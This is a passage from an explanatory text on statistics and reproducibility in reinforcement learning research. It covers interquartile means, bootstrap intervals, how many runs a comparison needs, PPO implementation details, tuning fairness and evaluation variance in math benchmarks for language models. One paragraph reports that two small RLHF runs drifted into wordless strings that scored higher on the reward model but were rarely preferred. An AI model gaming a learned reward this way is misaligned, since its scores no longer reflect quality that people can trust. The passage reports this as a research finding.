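Few researchers have the computing power for 100 runs. On the full Atari benchmark, where agents train for far longer on more than 50 games, even five runs per game take over 1,000 GPU-days. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for statistics that get more information from a small sample.

Their main proposal is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of all scores. Take eight invented scores, pooled from several games and runs and sorted:

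0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 1.0, 1.3, 8.0

Dropping the two lowest and two highest scores leaves 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, so the interquartile mean is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. The ordinary mean is 1.5, which is higher than seven of the eight scores. If the top score were 1.4 instead of 8.0, the ordinary mean would drop to about 0.68 and the interquartile mean would stay at 0.6.

The median of the eight scores is 0.55. If the three lowest scores fell to zero, the median would not change, but the interquartile mean would drop to 0.525. The interquartile mean is steadier than the median because it uses more of the data. SPR's expected median changed by 0.05 between three runs and 100, while its expected interquartile mean changed by only 0.006.

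The second proposal is a confidence interval from the stratified bootstrap, which treats each game as a separate stratum. With three runs on each of 26 games, it works like this:

1. From the three scores on the first game, draw three at random, allowing repeats. Do the same for every other game.
2. Compute the interquartile mean of the resulting 78 scores.
3. Repeat both steps many times (the team used 50,000 repetitions).
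4. Report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the results.

An ordinary bootstrap on one game with three runs can produce only ten different samples, and three scores poorly represent the range of results the algorithm might produce. Across 26 games there are 10²⁶ combinations, and errors on individual games partly cancel. The team checked the method against 200 runs of DER. For averages over all 26 games, intervals from about ten runs contained the true value close to 95 percent of the time, but intervals from three runs were too narrow. For a single game, even 30 runs were often too few, consistent with the earlier warning by Colas and colleagues.

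The interval also applies only to the chosen games. When the team resampled games as well as runs on the full Atari benchmark, the intervals became much wider. An author claiming that a method is good at Atari games in general needs that wider interval.

The team released the method as a Python library called rliable, along with all their individual runs. The library also plots performance profiles, curves that show the share of runs scoring above each value.

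They then applied these tools to results on other benchmarks. On six simulated robot tasks, the intervals for most algorithms overlapped heavily, and most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were claimed to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, the team estimated the chance that a run of the newer method beats a run of the older one on a randomly chosen game. This chance was only 50 to 70 percent for several claimed improvements, and 40 to 50 percent for one.

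An improvement can be real even if the new method wins only 64 percent of paired runs. If scores are normally distributed, a method that is better by half a standard deviation on every game would win at that rate. A user who trained once with each method would then have a 36 percent chance of seeing the older one win.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The Atari study gives a number of runs for one benchmark. A standard formula for comparing two averages applies more generally. Let n be the number of runs per method, δ the smallest true gap worth detecting, and σ the standard deviation between runs, assumed equal for both methods.

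1. The mean of n independent runs has variance σ²/n.
2. The variances of independent quantities add, so the difference between the two means has variance 2σ²/n. Its standard error is therefore σ√(2/n).
3. A two-sided test at significance level α reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds z<sub>α/2</sub> standard errors. For α = 0.05, z<sub>α/2</sub> is 1.96.
4. If the true gap is δ, the observed gaps scatter around δ, and all but a share β of them lie above δ minus z<sub>β</sub> standard errors. For β = 0.2, z<sub>β</sub> is 0.84.

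To detect the gap with probability 1 − β, that lower point has to reach the test's threshold:

$$\delta - z_\beta\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n} = z_{\alpha/2}\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With the usual values (5 percent significance and an 80 percent chance of detection), each method needs about 16 times (σ/δ)² runs. A gap of one standard deviation needs 16 runs per method, and a gap of half a standard deviation needs 63. The TRPO runs that Henderson and colleagues split into two groups had a standard deviation of at least 600 points, by the rough estimate above, so detecting a 300-point improvement on them would take at least 63 runs of each method.

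The number of runs needed to confirm an improvement is inversely proportional to the square of its size, δ, so small improvements require many runs. The same holds for language models, where *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) estimates that confirming a two-point gain takes about 100 runs per configuration and confirming a five-point gain takes 16.

Colas and colleagues worked through a comparison on HalfCheetah. They trained two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its network weights. Five runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, a gap of 1,382, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. When the standard deviations differ, the sum of their squares takes the place of 2σ²:

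$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (1341^2 + 990^2)}{1382^2} \approx 11.4$$

The comparison needs 12 runs of each version. Colas's team got ten because they used a one-sided test, which checks for a gap in only one direction. Even with this test, they estimated that a comparison with five runs would miss a true gap of this size 51 percent of the time. With a two-sided test, the chance of missing it is about two-thirds.

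A second comparison used ten runs of each version. The gap was now 1,633 and statistically significant. The standard deviations were now 1,086 and 1,454, so the version that had looked more consistent in the first comparison now looked less consistent.

### Why the formula promises too much for small samples

The formula treats σ as known. In practice, researchers estimate it from the same few runs, so the test requires a larger gap to allow for error in that estimate. With three runs per method, the threshold is about 2.8 standard errors or more instead of 1.96. This is why the formula gives nine runs for the one-sided version of the DDPG example, while Colas's team calculated ten.

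The discrepancy is larger with smaller samples. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) simulated thousands of comparisons between bell-shaped distributions and counted how often Welch's t-test found the true difference.

| True gap, in standard deviations | Runs per method by the formula | Simulated chance of detection |
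|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 37% with 3 runs, 77% with 5 |
| 1 | 16 | 55% with 10 runs, 86% with 20 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 69% with 50 runs, 94% with 100 |

According to the formula, four runs are enough for the largest gap, but even five fall just short of the intended 80 percent. The simulations fit the formula well for the smaller gaps.

A researcher can make a worse error before the experiment begins by estimating σ from a small pilot study. With five runs, the estimate is about 6 percent too low on average, and an estimate 40 percent too low is not unusual. In one example by Colas and colleagues, an error of that size leads a researcher to plan seven runs when the comparison needs 17. They recommended at least 20 runs in the pilot, and then more runs in the experiment than the calculation gives. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because most published experiments have fewer than 20 runs.

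The 2019 paper also includes a large real sample, with 192 runs each of two later algorithms on HalfCheetah. TD3 is a descendant of DDPG, and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic) adds a reward for keeping its policy's actions varied. SAC outperformed TD3 by 0.93 standard deviations. Colas and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 runs would be enough to detect this gap. But when they resampled the same runs with a slightly larger gap of 1.0, ten runs detected it only about 60 percent of the time. The formula gives 19 runs for a gap of 0.93, which is probably more accurate.

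Small samples can also look more certain than large ones. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must earn reward while respecting safety limits, includes 20 runs of every baseline on eight tasks. The 95 percent interval extended about 90 percent of the mean on each side with two runs, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. But on two of the tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. On the hardest tasks, the interval still extended about 30 percent of the mean on each side with 20 runs, since some runs never learned a useful policy.

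More runs also can't correct for a poorly chosen setting. On one *CRAX* task, reducing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of the previous leader. A thousand runs at the original setting would have given more precise reward estimates but still ranked these methods below that leader.

### What an average leaves out

All these methods estimate an algorithm's average performance. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an algorithm from the agents it produces, as a biologist distinguishes a subspecies of rat from individual rats. A precise average describes the algorithm, but a single trained agent may perform differently.

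A trained agent's scores also vary from game to game. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every trained agent play 100 games. On Breakout, PPO's scores covered almost the whole range possible in the first level. The paper summarizes them as 209.3 ± 3.2, where 3.2 is the standard error. If this was calculated over all 1,000 games, as seems likely, the standard deviation is about 100 points.

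A standard error computed from all ten agents' pooled games is a poor guide to how an eleventh agent would perform. To cover new agents, it would have to be computed from the ten agents' averages.

On the game Q\*bert, the scores of an algorithm called A2C formed two clusters, and its average of 2,425 fell between them, where few games ended. Individual trained agents produced scores in both clusters, so the variation came from evaluation rather than training. On Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the researchers combined agents trained with different random seeds. Choosing a better seed might therefore help on Space Invaders but not on Q\*bert, yet an overall average with a standard error can't distinguish the two cases. Clary and colleagues recommended publishing the distribution of scores for a few seeds, which adds little computation because testing a trained agent takes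 much less than training another.

### One hundred runs on 59 control tasks

Tanaka and Mahmood measured the spread between training runs on a much larger scale. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. PPO runs lasted ten million steps and SAC runs one million. They scored each run by its average return over all of training, so an agent that learned late scored lower than one that learned early, even if both performed equally well by the end.

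They first checked whether the scores followed a bell curve. A standard normality test found no significant departure from one in about 32 percent of the distributions. The others were mostly lopsided or had two peaks. T-tests can still be valid for such scores, because averages of many runs come closer to a bell curve than the runs themselves. However, in 2019 simulations by Colas's team, Welch's test on lopsided scores could report false differences about 10 percent of the time instead of the intended 5, even with large samples.

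The clearest case was a task in which the agent has to swing a pendulum upright. About 30 percent of PPO runs failed, with scores near 0. The range of one standard deviation around the mean did not include those runs. Suppose, as a simplified example, that 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation about 370, so "560 ± 370" covers scores from 190 to 930. That range includes none of the failures, and no run scores near 560.

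Other summaries are no better. The standard error for these 100 runs would be 37, which would make the algorithm look very consistent. The interquartile mean would discard 25 of the 30 failures and give a score of 720. Agarwal and colleagues designed it for combining many tasks, where ignoring extreme scores is useful, but on this one task it would hide most of the failures.

Tanaka and Mahmood object more generally to using confidence intervals as a sign of reliability. More runs narrow the interval without reducing the spread between runs. With 10,000 pendulum runs, the interval would be tiny, but a new run would still fail about 30 percent of the time.

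The objection is right about what an interval means, but intervals are still useful for comparing algorithms, because a researcher who wants to know which method is better on average needs the uncertainty of the averages. An engineer who will train one controller for a real robot needs the spread instead. Agarwal and colleagues' performance profiles show the spread, but Tanaka and Mahmood consider a separate curve for every algorithm and task too laborious to read.

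They instead propose a single number per task, the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs as a percentage of the range of possible scores. For tasks without a known range, they used the lowest and highest returns in their own experiments. On 21 tasks where every algorithm made progress in at least some runs, this spread averaged 29 percent for PPO and 20 percent for SAC. It averaged 12 percent for TD-MPC, a newer algorithm that plans ahead with a learned model of the task.

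A small spread can also mean that every run failed. On 17 of 48 tasks, even TD-MPC's 95th-percentile run scored below 200 out of 1,000, so the averages exclude those tasks. PPO's 95th-percentile run scored that low on 26 tasks. Each algorithm used mostly the same settings on every task, so tuning for each task might have reduced both the failures and the spread.

For comparison, they trained image-recognition networks 100 times on each of three standard datasets. This was supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labeled examples. The spread was at most 5 percent, and no run collapsed. Three well-studied image tasks can't represent all supervised learning, and scores close to the maximum have little room to vary. Still, the result fits Patterson and colleagues' point that the quality of the data an agent collects depends on what it has already learned. An agent that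 learns little early on collects poor data and may never catch up, whereas an image classifier gets the same examples however badly it starts.

Two algorithms can be easy to compare even when their scores vary widely between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood also ran Rainbow and its predecessor DQN 100 times each on five Atari games. Both algorithms' scores varied considerably, but averaged over the games, Rainbow's 5th percentile was 49 percent of the score range and DQN's 95th percentile was 28 percent. With a gap that large, a handful of runs would have been enough to rank them.

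Measuring the spread takes many runs, whichever statistic an author chooses. If 30 percent of runs fail, a set of five runs will include no failures about one time in six, and a set of three about one time in three. In those cases, neither a percentile range nor a plot of every learning curve could show that the algorithm sometimes fails. Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that their measure is harder to apply where a single run is very expensive, as with large language models.

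## PPO and TRPO: gains that came from the code

Training an algorithm a hundred times gives a precise average score for only one implementation. The 2017 codebase comparison had already found that three implementations of TRPO got very different scores. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) looked for the cause by examining the parts of the PPO and TRPO code. As described in their papers, the two algorithms differ mainly in how they limit each update, and researchers generally credited PPO's higher scores to its clipping.

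### Nine choices in the PPO code

The PPO program in OpenAI Baselines did several things that the PPO paper barely described or left out, and that the TRPO program did not do. Engstrom and colleagues list nine:

- Value clipping limits how far the value network's estimates move in one round of updates.
- Reward scaling divides each reward by a running measure of spread.
- A special initialization sets the size of the starting weights layer by layer.
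- Learning-rate decay shrinks the steps as training goes on.
- Reward clipping cuts off extreme rewards.
- Observation normalization rescales the inputs to mean 0 and variance 1.
- Observation clipping cuts off extreme inputs.
- The networks use tanh activations.
- Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than 0.5.

The team had only enough computing power to test every combination of the first four, 16 configurations in all. They trained each configuration on Walker2d and on Humanoid, a simulated human body, with five seeds at every learning rate in a grid, and kept the best learning rate. Reward scaling, learning-rate decay and initialization each changed the scores substantially, and PPO needed them to reach its highest scores. Value clipping had no clear benefit.

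### How reward scaling changes an update

Henderson's team had already found that DDPG's scores depend on the constant that multiplies its rewards. The PPO program sets its own divisor as training goes on:

1. After each reward r, it updates a running sum: R becomes 0.99 × R + r.
2. It adds the new R to its record of past values and computes their standard deviation, s.
3. It gives the learning algorithm r / s in place of r.

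Suppose an agent earns 5 points per step and s is 50. The algorithm then receives 0.1 per step. PPO discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward n steps ahead by 0.99ⁿ. At a steady 5 points per step, the discounted return approaches 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500, or 10 after scaling.

Scaling the rewards affects the policy only indirectly, because the Baselines code rescales the advantages in each batch to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which cancels any constant factor. But the value network now has to learn to output 10 instead of 500. Its output starts near zero, and its optimizer, Adam, takes steps of roughly the same size however large the error is, so it reaches 10 much sooner than it would reach 500. Until it does, the advantages are computed from poor value estimates, which makes the policy gradient noisier.

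Value clipping makes reward scaling matter more. With the usual range of 0.2, a value estimate gets no further push toward its target once it has moved 0.2 in a round of updates. At 0.2 per round, an estimate starting from zero needs about 50 rounds to reach 10 and about 2,500 to reach 500. A run of one million steps, with 2,048 steps per round, has only 488 rounds. These figures are rough because an update can overshoot the range, but they suggest that someone who copied value clipping without reward scaling could get a much worse program than someone who copied neither.

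The divisor s also changes during training. As the policy improves, R usually varies more, so s grows and the same reward is smaller after scaling than it was earlier.

### How much of PPO's lead came from the code

Engstrom and colleagues then tested PPO and TRPO, each with and without the code-level choices. They trained at least 80 agents for each score below, and the 95 percent intervals extend about 2 to 6 percent on either side of the score.

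| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, plain | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO, plain | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with code-level choices | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| PPO with code-level choices | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between the first row and the last. On Walker2d, PPO leads by 501 points. How much of that belongs to the code depends on which change comes first. Switching from plain TRPO to plain PPO loses 56 points, and adding the code-level choices then gains 557. In the opposite order, the code-level choices gain 259 points and the switch to PPO gains 242. Averaging the two orders gives one split per task:

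| Task | PPO's lead | Due to the code | Due to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 501 | 408 | 93 |
| Hopper | 470 | 397 | 73 |
| Humanoid | 220 | 288 | −68 |

By this measure, the code accounts for over 80 percent of the lead on two tasks and more than all of it on the third. This supports the paper's conclusion that most of PPO's gain came from the code. The paper also claims that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect once the code is the same, which is too strong. With the code-level choices in place, PPO does clearly better than TRPO on Walker2d and clearly worse on Humanoid.

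PPO's loss to TRPO on Humanoid may partly reflect tuning. The team searched for the best combination of code-level choices for TRPO, but gave PPO the combination used in OpenAI Baselines. They also varied TRPO's cap on update size during training.

They also removed PPO's clipping and kept the other choices. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, better than plain PPO on every task but well below full PPO on Walker2d. Clipping matters less than its reputation suggests, partly because it does nothing at the first step of each round, when the old and new policies are still identical. On Humanoid, they measured action probabilities regularly moving outside the clipping range even with clipping on.

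However, PPO without clipping still needs some way to keep its updates small. The search over settings for this version ended at learning rates five to seven and a half times lower than those for full PPO, so smaller steps probably replaced part of the effect of clipping.

### More than 50 choices in one program

For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues implemented over 50 such choices in a single program and trained more than 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. When they drew all the choices at random, the agents barely learned, probably because one bad value can ruin a run. They therefore sorted the choices into eight groups and varied one group at a time along with the learning rate, keeping everything else close to the PPO defaults.

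For each option, the study reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly what a researcher could expect after tuning the other choices in the group over 20 random configurations.

The team was most surprised by the effect of the policy's starting weights. Shrinking those in the last layer raised the score on Humanoid by 66 percent, and the team recommends making them 100 times smaller. The agent then begins with small actions centered on zero, whatever it observes. Papers rarely mention this setting, yet its effect is larger than PPO's 38 percent lead over plain TRPO on the same robot in Engstrom's table. The comparison is loose because the two teams scored agents differently.

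Observation normalization was essential on every task except Hopper. Normalizing the value network's targets was essential on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that target normalization changes how fast the value network learns, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

The ablations differ on other points. Learning-rate decay mattered a good deal in the Engstrom team's tests, but in the 2020 experiments it brought very small gains except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the gain was 15 percent. Value clipping, which had not helped in the earlier tests, hurt performance at every threshold. Tanh was the best activation function and ReLU the worst, although Henderson's team had usually found ReLU better in the policy network. Henderson's team changed one setting at a time, while the 2020 experiments retuned the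 learning rate along with the activation function, so the newer result is probably the better guide for a tuned agent.

The study also compared six formulas for the policy update. PPO's formula was the best on four tasks and among the best on the fifth, and the plain policy gradient did worse on all five. This shows that the algorithm matters when the alternative puts no limit on the size of an update. It does not contradict Engstrom's result, because TRPO was not among the six.

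### Thirty-seven details

Ablations identify which implementation choices matter, but a reimplementation needs all of them. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) links each detail to its line in the official code. Thirteen apply to every task, nine to Atari games, nine to robotics tasks, five to networks with memory and one to actions made of several parts.

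Readers couldn't have guessed some of these details from the PPO paper. The code hard-codes a small constant in the Adam optimizer as 10⁻⁵, a value the paper doesn't mention. It also makes the agent press the fire button at the start of some Atari games, and apparently nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI knows where that step came from.

Anyone reimplementing PPO also had to choose which version of the official code to reproduce. On the Atari game Breakout, PPO scored 275 in the original paper, 114 in the documentation for a 2018 version of the code, and 409 in the post's own run of the final 2020 version. The post's reimplementation faithfully copies the 2020 version, including value clipping and a mistaken treatment of episodes that hit the time limit. Keeping the flaws is the right decision for a reimplementation, since correcting them would have made any difference in scores harder to trace.

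They give two easy tests for a new PPO program. It should score about 400 on Breakout, and in the first batch of each round, before any update, the ratio of new to old action probabilities should be exactly 1. Any other ratio means the program is not reconstructing the policy that collected the data.

PPO implementations are still not interchangeable, despite the list. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) reports that even the high-performing ones differed significantly in nine games.

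### The best of k noisy scores

Even when two methods share all their code, comparing them can be unfair if one is tuned more. Agarwal's team simulated one form of this on Atari with a dummy hyperparameter, meaning one that has no effect on the algorithm.

Suppose two methods both average 3,000 points, with a standard deviation of 300 between runs, and changing their settings makes no difference. A researcher runs the baseline at its default settings, then tries ten settings of the new method, once each. The ten scores might be 2,710, 3,120, 2,890, 3,480, 3,010, 2,640, 3,250, 2,950, 3,060 and 2,890. Their mean is 3,000, but the researcher reports the best, 3,480, as a 16 percent improvement.

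For scores that follow a bell curve, the best result on average would be:

| Settings tried | Best single run | Best average of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 3,349 | 3,156 |
| 10 | 3,462 | 3,206 |
| 50 | 3,675 | 3,302 |

Averaging over five runs cuts the illusory gain by more than half. Rerunning the winning setting on new seeds removes it, because the new scores average 3,000.

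Settings usually differ, though, and then new seeds remove only the part of the gain that came from luck. If the true averages of the ten settings also vary around 3,000 with a standard deviation of 300, single-run scores have a standard deviation of √(300² + 300²), or about 424, and the best of ten scores averages 3,653. On new seeds, the chosen setting averages 3,326. The remaining gain of 326 points is real, but it comes from the search, and the baseline would have gained as much from trying ten settings of its own.

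In supervised learning, the standard way to choose settings is cross-validation, which tests them on data held back from training. Patterson and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has no general counterpart. The closest simple substitute is to use separate seeds for tuning and testing.

### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tested whether tuned settings perform as well on new seeds. One task was Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part arm above a line in as few steps as possible. Lower scores are better, and an episode ends after 500 steps. They tuned PPO with random search and with DEHB, which tries many settings briefly and trains the promising ones for longer. Each search had a budget of ten full training runs.

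| Seeds per setting during tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

When DEHB tunes on only one seed, the settings it chooses do very well on that seed, taking 71 steps, but take nearly five times as many on new seeds. If a paper compared that 71 for its own method with a rival's score on new seeds, the comparison would be worthless. Readers usually can't check for this, because authors rarely say which seeds they used for tuning.

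Luck in picking the best settings should matter less as the number of tuning seeds grows, and for random search it does. For DEHB, the gap stays around 300 steps or more even with ten seeds, so the best-of-k effect can't be the whole explanation. Eimer and colleagues suggest that more seeds make the search itself harder. That could explain why DEHB finds worse settings, but it hardly explains why those settings do well on ten seeds and fail on others.

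They advise giving the baseline and the new method the same tuning budget, testing on seeds not used for tuning, and reporting the search space and both sets of seeds. A fair budget need not be large. IDAAC's creators used 810 runs to tune the algorithm for Procgen games. On three of those games, DEHB with a budget of 64 runs ranked slightly ahead of their hand-picked settings on new seeds.

Equal tuning budgets still favor methods that are easy to tune. Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rates*, tried 64 settings for each of four algorithms that learn to reach goals from recorded data. In one maze, 59 percent of the settings for QRL reached at least 90 percent of its best result, compared with only 3 percent for GCIQL. Ten random tries would almost certainly find a good setting for QRL, but would find one for GCIQL only about a quarter of the time. On a task that involved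 moving a cube, GCIQL had the larger share of good settings. Anyone tuning a method on a new problem needs to know this share as well as the best score.

Unequal tuning also affects how researchers judge methods for training language models. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined claims that new optimizers make pretraining 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best optimizers were 1.4 times as fast for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Tuning therefore explains only part of the difference between the claimed speedups and the 1.1 times measured on the larger models, because the advantage also shrank as models grew.

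### Reproducing OpenAI's summarization models

In 2020 OpenAI used PPO to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. First, a pretrained model learned to imitate summaries written by people. Next, a second model, the reward model, learned from human comparisons to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. Finally, PPO trained the first model to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model produced in the first stage.

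Other groups found this kind of training hard to reproduce. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, published in ICLR Blogposts, describes how Shengyi Huang, who had also worked on the list of 37 details, tried with two colleagues to match the learning curves of OpenAI's 2019 code. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) then rebuilt the summarization work from scratch and listed 25 implementation details in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

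Several of these details concern the marker that ends a text. Programs fill short texts to a common length with a padding marker, and many programmers use the end marker as padding. Training ignores padding, so it then ignores the end marker too, and the model never learns to stop. The reward model gives a meaningful score only at the end marker, so Huang's team gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that had no end marker within 53 tokens.

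Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same model gives the same token a different probability each time. PPO's ratio then isn't 1 before the first update, and the program fails the test from the 2022 list.

Huang and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four seeds each. They used one learning rate throughout, where OpenAI had searched for a good one at each stage. What they reproduced was the pattern that larger models do better:

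- The imitation models' summaries overlapped more with the human ones as size increased.
- The reward models agreed with human preferences on 62.8, 66.9 and 68.9 percent of the validation pairs.
- The share of PPO summaries that beat the human-written ones also rose with size, to nearly 80 percent for the best 6.9-billion model. The two larger sizes outperformed the 1.3-billion model that OpenAI had released.

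GPT-3.5 judged these contests instead of people, and the team started from pretrained Pythia models rather than OpenAI's, so the work replicates the trend but not OpenAI's actual scores. GPT-3.5 may also favor longer summaries, and PPO's were longer, but PPO still beat the imitation models when the team compared summaries of similar length.

The smallest models were less reliable. In two of the 1-billion-parameter PPO runs, the model drifted far from its starting point and began producing strings of words without spaces. These runs scored higher than the others on the reward that PPO was maximizing, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. The overall accuracy of reward models of the same size had varied by only 0.2 percentage points between seeds. Learning from fixed data was far steadier than reinforcement learning, as with the image classifiers that Tanaka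 and Mahmood trained for comparison.

The catalogue describes a combination of details that worked, but mostly doesn't show which of them were necessary. Among the PPO details, the team tested only reward whitening, which is similar to reward scaling and divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Whitening led to shorter summaries that were preferred less often, but it made little difference when summaries of equal length were compared.

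### Details that now sit in shared frameworks

Researchers who train language models today mostly get implementation details from shared software, which makes controlled comparisons easier. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), for example, compares 51 training algorithms in one codebase with the same data and optimizer, and reports that their ranking changes with model size.

Using a shared framework also moves many choices into defaults that users may never look at. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced the histories of seven open-source frameworks. Of 1,598 general reinforcement learning methods proposed between January 2025 and June 2026, only 37 reached any of the seven. In a sample from 2025, 29 percent of the adopted methods changed only a coefficient, clipping range, mask or weight in an existing formula, compared with 9 percent of those not adopted.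 A few years earlier, many of these changes would have been unlisted details in a PPO implementation.

These implementation choices now have names and papers, but the names differ between frameworks and the defaults change. In August 2025, the TRL library began averaging the training objective over all tokens in a batch by default. If one answer has 100 tokens and another has 300, the longer one gets three times the weight, whereas averaging within each answer first would weight them equally. TRL's default penalty for drifting from the starting model is also zero. Two papers that both report "GRPO in TRL with default settings" may therefore have trained with different formulas, and a reader would need the version number to find out.

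## Mathematics scores of RL-trained language models, measured again

Groups that share a training framework can still test their models differently. In early 2025, many groups reported that a stage of reinforcement learning had raised a small language model's mathematics score by several points. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested the released models under one set of conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, and many of the gains shrank or disappeared.

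Much of the original evidence came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME 2024), a contest for strong high school students. It has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points on a scale of 100.

### Same model, different test conditions

Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured how much a model's score can vary when the model itself stays the same. They used nine models, six of which have 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek made one of these six, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (R1-Distill for short), by training a small Qwen model on answers from its much larger R1. Other groups made the other five by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill. The remaining three models have 7 billion parameters and learned from written solutions, without reinforcement learning.

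The team tested each model 20 times on AIME 2024, on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 (an easier contest) and on the 500 questions of MATH500. Only the evaluation seed changed. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023.

The text gives the variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but 15 is too high for a standard deviation on a 30-question test. If a model solves a question with probability p, its result on that question has variance p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Over 30 questions, the variances add up to at most 7.5, so the standard deviation is at most √7.5, or 2.7 questions, which is 9.1 points. Fifteen points makes sense as the difference between the highest and lowest of 20 scores.

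Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, retested the R1-Distill models with 64 answers per question. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, used a shorter maximum answer length to test a newer 4-billion-parameter model and several versions they had trained from it.

| What changed | Effect on the score | Measured by |
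|---|---|---|
| Evaluation seed | Up to 15 points on AIME 2024 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Hardware, across five computing clusters | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Evaluation framework | 0 and 4.5 points for two models on AIME 2024 | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
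| Answer limit, from 4,608 to 3,072 tokens | 5 to 9 points lower on AMC 2023 | Gkountouras and colleagues |
| Version of the AIME question file | Up to 3.9 points | Zhu and colleagues |
| Instruction before or after the question | Under 2 points | Zhu and colleagues |

Temperature sets how randomly the model chooses each token, and top-p excludes the least likely tokens. Higher temperatures raised peak scores but made scores less stable. A short answer limit cuts the model off before it reaches a result. Scores also fell when the team left out the chat template, the markers that show a model where a user's message begins and ends. The AIME files differ in how they handle the diagrams that accompany some questions.

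Most of these figures are the largest effects found, and some partly reflect chance. Rounding differences between GPUs should act like a new evaluation seed, without making the model better or worse on average. If each cluster's score is an average of ten evaluations, as elsewhere in the study, the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically differ by about 4 points by chance. Hardware may therefore account for only part of the 8 points.

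The framework result is uncertain too. One model scored 26.6 in both frameworks, and the second scored 22.2 in one and 17.7 in the other. With three evaluations in each framework, that 4.5-point gap is only about 1.7 standard errors.

Zhu and colleagues also found that if the program uses the same fixed seed every time it asks a question, the model mostly generates the same answer again. In 37 of 48 such tests with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score never changed after the first answer. A paper could therefore truthfully report an average over 16 answers that is no more precise than the score from one.

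### Why a 30-question test is unstable

Suppose a model always solves 5 of the 30 questions, never solves 17, and has an even chance on the other 8. It gets 9 right on average, or 30 percent. Only the 8 uncertain questions vary, so the standard deviation is √(8 × 0.25), or 1.4 questions, which is 4.7 percentage points. R1-Distill's retest scores were very close to this, averaging 28.7 percent with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

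A test with 500 questions and the same mix of difficulty would have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Averaging K answers per question also divides the standard deviation by √K. For R1-Distill, ten answers reduce it from 4.8 to 1.5 points, and 64 reduce it to 0.6. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluations on small tests.

Repeated evaluations are consistent with this calculation. When Zhu and colleagues ran their whole AIME 2024 evaluation twice with 64 answers per question, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2 both times and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.4 and 55.8. With 32 answers per question, scores were generally within about a point of the 64-answer average.

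### Chance in the choice of questions

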